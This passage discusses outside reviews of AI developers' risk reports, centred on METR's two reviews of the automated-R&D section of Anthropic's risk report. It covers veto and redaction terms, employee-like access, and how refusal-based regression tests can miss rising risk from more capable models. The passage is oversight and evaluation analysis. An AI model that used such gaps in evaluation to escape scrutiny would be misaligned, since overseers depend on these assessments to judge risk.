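A reader can consistently accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it, but the reason for accepting it still determines when it stops being justified. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough harm, a more capable model could raise the risk even if it refused exactly the same prompts as its predecessor. A regression suite would show no change, so someone would have to notice that the main reason for the earlier conclusion no longer held.

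Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Still, a right of veto weakens this kind of evidence in general, because the public may never learn about an unfavourable review that a developer blocks.

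In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The next month, METR published another review, this one of the report's section on the automation of AI research and based on much more non-public information. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A hospital that commissions an outside assessment could ask for the same terms.

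In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but concluded that the report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim. METR was less critical in its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, for the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
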